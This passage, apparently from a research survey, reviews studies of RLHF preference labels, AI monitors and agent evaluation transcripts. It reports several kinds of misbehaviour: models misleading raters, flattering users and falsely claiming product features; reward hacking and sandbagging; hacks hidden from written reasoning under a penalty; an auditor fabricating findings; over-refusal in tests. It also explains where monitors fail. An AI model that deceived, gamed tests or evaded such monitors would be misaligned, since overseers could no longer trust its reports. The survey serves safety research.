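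In 44 PRISM cases, a rater gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about.

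PluriHarms compared raters' scores for three pairs of requests, where each pair said the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency as

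inconsistency = variance of scores within a harm theme / variance of scores across random prompts

and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To test the classifications, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Using only consistent raters changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. The two together make 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. Filtering alone flips about 11%.

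Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests. The measure is also flawed because requests within a theme range from mild to severe. A rater who gives everything about child safety a 95 looks consistent, while one who separates the mild requests from the severe ones looks erratic. This might explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

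### Swapped choices and reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer connecting Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

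The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Some participants may have noticed the swap without saying so, since 40% showed some form of awareness. But if raters can't recognize their own choices a moment later, they probably didn't hold many of those preferences firmly.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a training dataset to see whether developers would notice. Reversing 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the model's rewards for chosen and rejected answers was a better warning sign. This gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

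With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about preferences. The answer that the reward model scored highest, out of as many as 64, was no better than one picked at random, according to a second reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching it would have seen what looked like progress. The scores also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels).

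### Wrong answers that win approval

Work from 2023 had found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had learned to write longer and worse answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on approval also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

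Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the answer with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests. To train the model on questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a typical rater's checks.

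| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote while failing most of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

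The training behind these results was less ordinary than it appeared, although they became a standard example of how ordinary training can teach a model to mislead. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, and 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model eventually gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

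The critics then reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as reward rose. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it again did not fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check. The critics have the better case on what the experiment implies about well-built training, because a competent developer would avoid both problems. The human results still matter for cases like this one, where the reward can't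 depend on the facts. The models learned to sound right, and people who did have the passage approved more of their mistakes.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) isolates this pressure by rewarding models only for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Preference labels usually reward accuracy to some extent, so this is an extreme case.

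### Why training can increase flattery

Raters who like being agreed with can teach a model to flatter, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the chance of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections scored higher, the same training would reduce agreement. A model that never agreed with the false belief before training would not start agreeing with it.

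To see how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger batch produced more flattery on those prompts and less on the rest. So preference training can increase or reduce flattery depending on the prompt, and an average over all prompts would hide the ones where flattery increases.

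Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. A thumbs-up button works this way, and OpenAI's use of such clicks played a part in the flattering GPT-4o update.

Replacing people with AI raters doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the rest in 4 to 33%. Some of the nine seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without an explanation, it accepted the false claim in 52% of trials, up from 1.5%, though six models still nearly always caught the error. Under open pressure to change its mind, the median model gave way in 91%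 of trials. None of the fifteen is among the strongest models of late 2026.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) also found that AI raters yield more often to rebuttals that contain more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is correct. But fuller rebuttals improved the raters' accuracy more than short ones did, so giving way to an argument isn't always a fault.

### What richer labels recover

A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information. Researchers have tried to collect more information from raters, or to keep more of what they already have.

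Written reasons can show why a rater made a mistake. Wen and colleagues read their raters' comments and found that one had trusted an answer because of statistics the model had invented, which an approval label would not have shown. But Wu's participants wrote explanations for choices they had never made, and these were no shorter, and took no longer to write, than explanations of their real choices. Written reasons are therefore useful evidence of what makes an answer appealing, but weaker evidence of what decided the choice.

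Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately can show developers a trade-off between them that they would otherwise make without noticing. In the hidden-context experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model only on helpfulness labels, and it scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of the trick prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely made that mistake, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

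A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement, however. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a rubric that divides misleading language into four types, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but deceptive. They tested it with 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another. Agreement between individuals ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An AI judge using the rubric matched the majority 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to majority opinion, but on many items the majority was slim.

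Ratings of strength recover how much better one answer is, as Whitfill and Slocum found when they asked raters to name a price. Siththaranjan and colleagues' ranges of values need only the usual labels. In one version, each answer has an average value μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. The model can estimate how much of the variation in value comes from the answers themselves and not from hidden context. This share was 89% for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for a mixture of the two, so the method detected the mixing without being told about it. It could not say what the hidden factor was.

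The ranges made the reward model safer only when Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range. When they used the middle of the range, the models scored harmful answers above safe ones on 30 to 32% of the trick prompts, more often than an ordinary reward model did.

Li and colleagues preserved disagreement differently, by predicting each person's judgment separately. These personalized predictions matched people's harm ratings better than a single prediction for everyone, though still far from perfectly. Predicting individual judgments only makes sense for people with stable views, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues want to test consistency first.

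Developers can also test what a reward model has learned to favor. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user tests for flattery, and Wu's correlation tests for length. Both methods can find only features that someone thinks to test for.

Many of these methods still end in a single number:

| Method | Extra cost | What happens to the extra detail |
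|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | About 5% more labels for a basic check | Developers can give unstable raters less weight in one reward |
| Written reasons | Time to write and read them | Standard training uses only the choice |
| Separate criteria | Labels for each criterion | Lost if developers combine the scores |
| Ratings of strength | 6 to 10% more rater time | Part of it survives in one reward |
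| Range of values | No new labels, but a more complex reward model | Reduced to the low end of the range |
| Personalized predictions | Many ratings from each person | Kept for each person, but a shared filter needs one rule |
| Feature tests | 128 generated answers per prompt in the flattery test | Developers can subtract a penalty from one reward |

Scoring an answer with a single number isn't necessarily a failure, because training has to favor some answers over others. If developers use the low end of a range as the score, they can at least see that rule and change it.

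### Failures tied to preference labels

The evidence is strongest for persuasive errors and flattery. Persuasive errors appeared in experiments with human raters and, in a different form, in experiments that rewarded only persuasion. The size of this effect in well-built training is still unknown. Researchers have an explanation for flattery, and a test on public reward models confirmed the explanation's predictions.

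The argument that preference labels harm a minority of users rests more on theory. The students who need a Pell Grant are hypothetical, and none of these experiments followed a real group that was harmed. Li and colleagues did find systematic differences between raters. People with more experience of online toxicity rated requests as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters rated them as less harmful. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combined with one another, so the groups' ratings overlap heavily. A majority label still hides these differences, and a filter trained on it may suit some users less well than others.

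Harm can also appear after the rating, when a user finds out that a pleasing answer was false. Liang and colleagues studied a simulated shop in which users could see prices but had to ask an AI assistant about features. They compared a model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed the product had what the user wanted 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 12% to 68%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggest that it had stopped reporting them rather than become much more confused about the products. A customer could give this assistant a high rating at the end of the chat and discover the missing feature only when the product arrives.

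## Experiments on classifiers and monitors

In the simulated shop, a customer may learn about a missing feature only when the product arrives. A company that wants to catch such failures sooner across millions of conversations has to rely on automatic detectors. Detectors are easier to test than human raters, because researchers can collect transcripts with known failures and count how many a detector catches.

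### How a detector produces a number

Some detectors read text and others read a model's internal state. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Developers set w and b by training the probe on harmful and harmless examples. A text classifier often ends with the same formula, but it is a separate model that reads the text and computes its own activations. Developers can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose language model to read a transcript and write a suspicion score. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI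 system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

A probe scores every token, so developers must decide how to combine the scores. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 0.9 each and all other tokens score 0.01. The average is about 0.46 in a 20-token message but about 0.02 in a 1,000-token message, although the harmful passage is the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in early 2026 that probes using a simple average missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. A design that averaged the scores over stretches of ten tokens and kept the highest average missed 3%, without any training on long texts.

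### Thresholds and base rates

A threshold turns the score into a flag. How many of the flags are real depends on the detector's recall, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags) and the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful):

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 95 of the harmful conversations but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and at five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find the 95.

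Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. The table shows this for an idealized detector whose scores follow a bell curve for harmless conversations and another of the same width, centered on a higher score, for harmful ones.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 0.9% |
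| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 85 | 15 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 68 | 32 | 40% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 49 | 51 | 83% |

With the last setting, the detector misses more than half of the harmful conversations, and the ones it misses are those that most resemble ordinary conversations. Reviewers might still think the detector excellent, because they would find that five flags in six are real.

A second detector can ease this trade-off. In a system that Anthropic's researchers described in early 2026, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a text classifier's. The probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

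### How much the monitor reads

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. Some replies look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question, so the researchers replaced both with one that reads each reply in the context of the conversation. The rate at which people hired to attack the system found serious weaknesses then fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

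Developers who monitor agents must decide whether the monitor should read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A reasoning model in training had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high grade in a way the graders did not intend. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the reasoning model and caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

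Later tests suggest that the benefit of showing monitors an agent's written reasoning depends on where the evidence of misbehavior is. METR (2025) built a collection of labeled agent transcripts called MALT and hid the reasoning from some monitors. This made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in an agent's code. However, few of the reward hacking runs had any reasoning to hide. Monitors that couldn't see the reasoning were worse at detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A deliberate mistake may look the same as an accidental one in the agent's output.

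METR (2026) also gave agents a secret side task, such as installing a particular program, to carry out during ordinary software work. The monitors knew only about the main task, and the researchers set each threshold so that monitors flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they could not see its reasoning and 80% if they could. The introduction to the results gives a gap of over 50 points, which does not match these figures. When GPT-5 was the monitor, it tended to fail on runs where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write down an answer, often a short one.

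Reasoning helped much less against Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the clues, but monitors also caught it very often without the summaries. In the MALT tests, shortening the reasoning by half or more, making it vague or mixing languages did little harm to monitoring. So a summary of an agent's reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. The value of any version of the reasoning depends on what the model writes. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

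Summaries of many transcripts can hide evidence found in individual ones. Anthropic's researchers trained three versions of a model to sabotage work related to the company, one blatantly and two subtly. An automated auditor working alone flagged only the blatant one. It had produced incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averages and summaries obscured them. A human auditor using the same tool identified all three after reading individual high-scoring transcripts.

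Monitors can also perform worse when they have more to read. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that strong monitors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Kezendirane's own experiment used much shorter transcripts. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could raise its visible completion score by dropping unfinished orders or marking them complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed 60 runs to determine what happened in each. The agent tried one of these exploits in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35.

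Two monitors read the full log of each run twice, once alone and once with a list of changes, such as which required orders the agent had removed. Their instructions named the two exploits and excluded honest mistakes.

| Monitor | Full log: exploits caught | Full log: honest failures flagged | With list: exploits caught | With list: honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
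| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

With the list, the smaller model raised twice as many false alarms and the larger one missed more exploits. A program had computed the list from the log, so the list contained no extra information. The way evidence is presented evidently affects monitors, though 14 exploits are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Rewriting the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold. With a broader definition of manipulation and the added list, the smaller model flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 of the 14 exploits. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure. Developers who can describe an exploit exactly may not need a language model to find it.

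### AI auditors and their false alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's MALT tests with newer models in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* and got some of the strongest results for AI monitors. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behavior of interest. In METR's set-up, a language model reads a transcript in chunks, with the opening messages repeated for context, and scores it from 0 to 10.

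Hall and Thompson kept the prompt close to METR's. Their auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, plus GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. The researchers also added a second dataset of risky behavior by agents working for real users.

According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the best auditors caught 98% of the reward hacking (GPT-5) and 71 to 81% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The 98% is less certain than it looks, because the MALT dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and METR warned that its estimates were noisy. A year earlier, METR's best monitors had caught 87% of reward hacking at the same false-positive rate, and GPT-5 was the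 strongest model then too.

If the 5% false-alarm rate applies, 3,000 false alarms imply 60,000 harmless runs, so misbehavior would have to occur in about 3 to 4% of runs to produce 2,000 catches. That is plausible for some common failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. But if only 100 conversations in 10 million were harmful, an auditor with 98% recall would catch 98 of them and raise about 500,000 false alarms.

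Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not yet suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An analyst can correct for the expected false alarms:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 7% of runs, the estimated share of runs with the behavior is about 2.2%. If the false-positive rate is really 6%, the estimate falls to 1.1%. Analysts therefore need to know the false-positive rate very accurately. For behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, even a tiny error in that rate would be larger than the frequency they are trying to estimate.

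The test cases probably make the auditors look better than they would be on subtle failures. METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and using language models, so the collection lacks any hacks that all these methods missed. For most of its sandbagging runs, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model edit mentions of the instruction out of the reasoning. METR says such prompted examples are often obvious. Its monitors still missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its code, and the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0.

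Auditors do much worse when the failure is deliberate sabotage of research. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 33 ways of sabotaging a project. With two audits per transcript, each model at least partly identified 17 of the 33, as many as human experts found in three to six pooled audits per transcript. Unlike the human experts, the models could not run experiments to check their suspicions. The paper warns that the auditors would not distinguish sabotaged work from honest work well enough where sabotage is rarer.

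If developers train auditors to improve them, the choice of reward matters. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behavior in other models, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better one. They also had to train the auditor on models with nothing wrong, because otherwise it raised too many false alarms.

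Even a correct flag helps only if the reviewer believes it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and concluding from the model's explanations that the grader was broken. Closer reading showed that the explanations gave different numbers from the code, and that the grader was right. AI reviewers can make a similar mistake. Hall and Thompson quote METR investigators, who warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read transcripts, often accepted an agent's view of events without question.

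### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

If written reasoning helps monitors catch reward hacking, developers may want to penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

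The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analyzed it afterwards to estimate the effect of the penalty. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions.
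- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone counting mentions of shortcuts would have reported an improvement while the behavior was getting worse. If the 26% increase roughly reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The recall of a monitor that recognized every hack mentioned in the reasoning, but had no other evidence, would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

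To see why this can happen, suppose an honest attempt earns 0.8 points on average, a hack earns 1, and mentioning a hack subtracts 0.5.

| Behavior | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a hack | Penalty for hacking itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hack, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training without a penalty rewards hacking whether or not the model mentions it. If mentioning a hack is penalized, the model gets the most reward by hacking without mentioning it. Only a penalty for the hack itself makes honesty the best choice, and to apply one, developers need some other way to detect hacks.

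In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, although two runs are weak evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI's 2025 study tested such a penalty deliberately and found much the same. When Baker and colleagues added a penalty based on a monitor of the model's reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to hack at a high rate.

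Both companies conclude that developers should avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who sees a model planning to cheat must then leave the plan unpunished and find another way to discourage the cheating. Baker and colleagues call this kind of drawback a "monitorability tax". In return, the reasoning remains useful for checking whether other training has worked.

Avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release and tracks the properties that make it possible to monitor them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this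 when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### Failures that fall through

A detector that scores one step at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the kettle run. Kezendirane cites work by Mittapalli and colleagues in which combining evidence across steps helped monitors when the relevant actions were far apart. Some failures are hard to identify even from a whole transcript. METR notes that an agent that underperforms on purpose may look like a weaker model in any single run, and that researchers may need to compare its performance across tasks to detect this.

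Other failures are visible only to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do. In METR's side-task experiment, monitors often noticed the suspicious action and then excused it. GPT-4o, for example, saw an agent run a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses, and reasoned that this might be part of an assignment to get a password from a chatbot. Context is also needed to tell cheating from honest failure. Kezendirane constructed three runs with a perfect visible score in which the agent had completed only half the work. In one it had made honest mistakes, and in the other two it had manipulated the score. Kezendirane could tell them apart only by undoing the manipulation and recalculating the score.

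Detectors also do poorly on categories that nobody trained or instructed them to find. Kezendirane tested this with an exploit that no instructions mentioned, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding extra orders to the task and completing those. Gemini caught all ten scripted examples of the two known exploits but none of the first five examples of the new one, and none of 25 more in a later test. Broadening the definition to cover any action that raised the score without real progress did not help. The two-rule program had no rule for the new exploit either.

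Yet Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly in its explanation before classifying the run as an incomplete task. Given the full log, the smaller Llama monitor flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 similar honest runs, but every explanation described something that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders. When Kezendirane added the list of changes to the input, the Llama monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. A developer who compared only the flags from the full logs would have chosen the Llama monitor, and would have learned how unreliable it was only by reading its explanations or changing its input.

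## What evaluation transcripts show that pass rates leave out

Like a monitor's flags, benchmark scores can mislead people who read nothing else. Several groups of evaluators have therefore read the transcripts of runs that a grader had already marked as passes or failures. They found that some agents had passed by cheating, and others had failed because the test was faulty. In some runs, the agent had reached the right result by breaking rules.

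### What people assume when they rely on a score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a benchmark score to decide whether to release or buy an agent makes three assumptions, and that each can fail separately:

- **The score reflects what the agent can do.** This fails if the agent found the answers online, or if a broken tool stopped a capable agent. Researchers call this internal validity.
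- **The agent can do the same in real use.** This fails if real work requires something the benchmark doesn't check, such as readable code. Researchers call this external validity.
- **The agent will do it safely.** This fails if the agent completes its tasks but breaks rules or causes damage along the way.

They drew up this list after reading hundreds of logs from public leaderboards, and compared their findings with reports by evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

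Many benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, and which assumption this undermines depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The limit makes the score too low if the benchmark is meant to measure general hacking skill. If it is meant to measure only what the agent can do within that limit, the score is accurate but is of little use for predicting what an attacker could do with more tokens. In one analysis of cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens, with each tenfold increase adding about the same amount.

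### How transcript analysis works

Transcript analysis is the systematic reading of transcripts, by people or language models, to find behavior that scores don't show. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, contributed to a guide to the method with AISI and other evaluators, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The work usually has five steps.

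1. **Choose a question.** "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague to answer consistently. "Did the agent get the answer from a source outside the task?" is better.
2. **Write a rubric.** The analyst reads example transcripts, notes the cases that could be confused with the target behavior, and turns the question into a list of conditions.
3. **Run a reader model.** A language model applies the rubric to every transcript. Common tools for this are Docent, from the research group Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs.
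4. **Check the labels by hand.** People label a sample of transcripts, preferably ones that played no part in writing the rubric, and measure the reader model's precision and recall against their own labels.
5. **Link the labels to outcomes.** The analyst compares how often the behavior occurs in passing and failing runs.

CAISI (2025) describes a system in which three models review transcripts for cheating. Each model gets the transcript, the original score, a rubric with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug. It returns a verdict with a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average confidence was at least 5.

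Counting how often a behavior occurs doesn't show whether it affected the score. Suppose an agent makes 200 runs and takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 of them. It passes 30 of those 40 runs and 80 of the other 160, so its pass rate is 55%. If the evaluator stops counting passes that relied on the shortcut, the rate drops to 40%. The agent's ability without the shortcut may be higher than 40%, because it might have solved some of those tasks another way. If nearly all the shortcuts had occurred in failed runs, they would hardly have inflated the score, though they might still be a safety concern.

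The comparison doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the passes, since agents may take shortcuts more often on easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims unless the evaluator has run an experiment or something close to one.

### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on the airline version of the customer service benchmark τ-bench. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 tasks. Their measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds five times out of five. If an agent has succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

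pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts gets 126/252, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, especially ones where stronger agents did worse, and used them to write a rubric for identifying flawed tasks. Under the rubric, a failed run points to a flawed task only if the agent followed the written policy and did what the customer asked, and a fault in the benchmark best explains the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

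Twenty-five of the 50 airline tasks had flaws. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the score was bound to nearly double without them. The ranking of the agents probably changed much less, because a task that every agent fails lowers all their scores in the same proportion.

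Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents failed, and discarding such tasks can inflate any score. But they also had to identify a specific defect in each task they removed. After finishing, they discovered that researchers at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 they had removed. This agreement makes it unlikely that they simply removed the hardest tasks.

They then used the 25 sound tasks to study how agents respond to pressure. In 13 of them, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. A language model counted the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

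With only 13 tasks, the fourfold difference is a rough estimate. The score also reflected these violations, since an improper refund changes the database and normally makes the run fail. But wrongly granting a refund and wrongly refusing one both score zero, and an airline that expects customers to haggle would want to know which mistake its agent tends to make.

### Scores that are too low

Refusals can clearly make a score too low. The AI Security Institute tested agents based on nine models on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. This produced 6,390 transcripts, or ten attempts per task for each model. One agent refused to follow the instructions in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily, and about 30% of their messages said in effect that the task was impossible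 with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every time. In a pass rate, all of these count as failures to solve the task.

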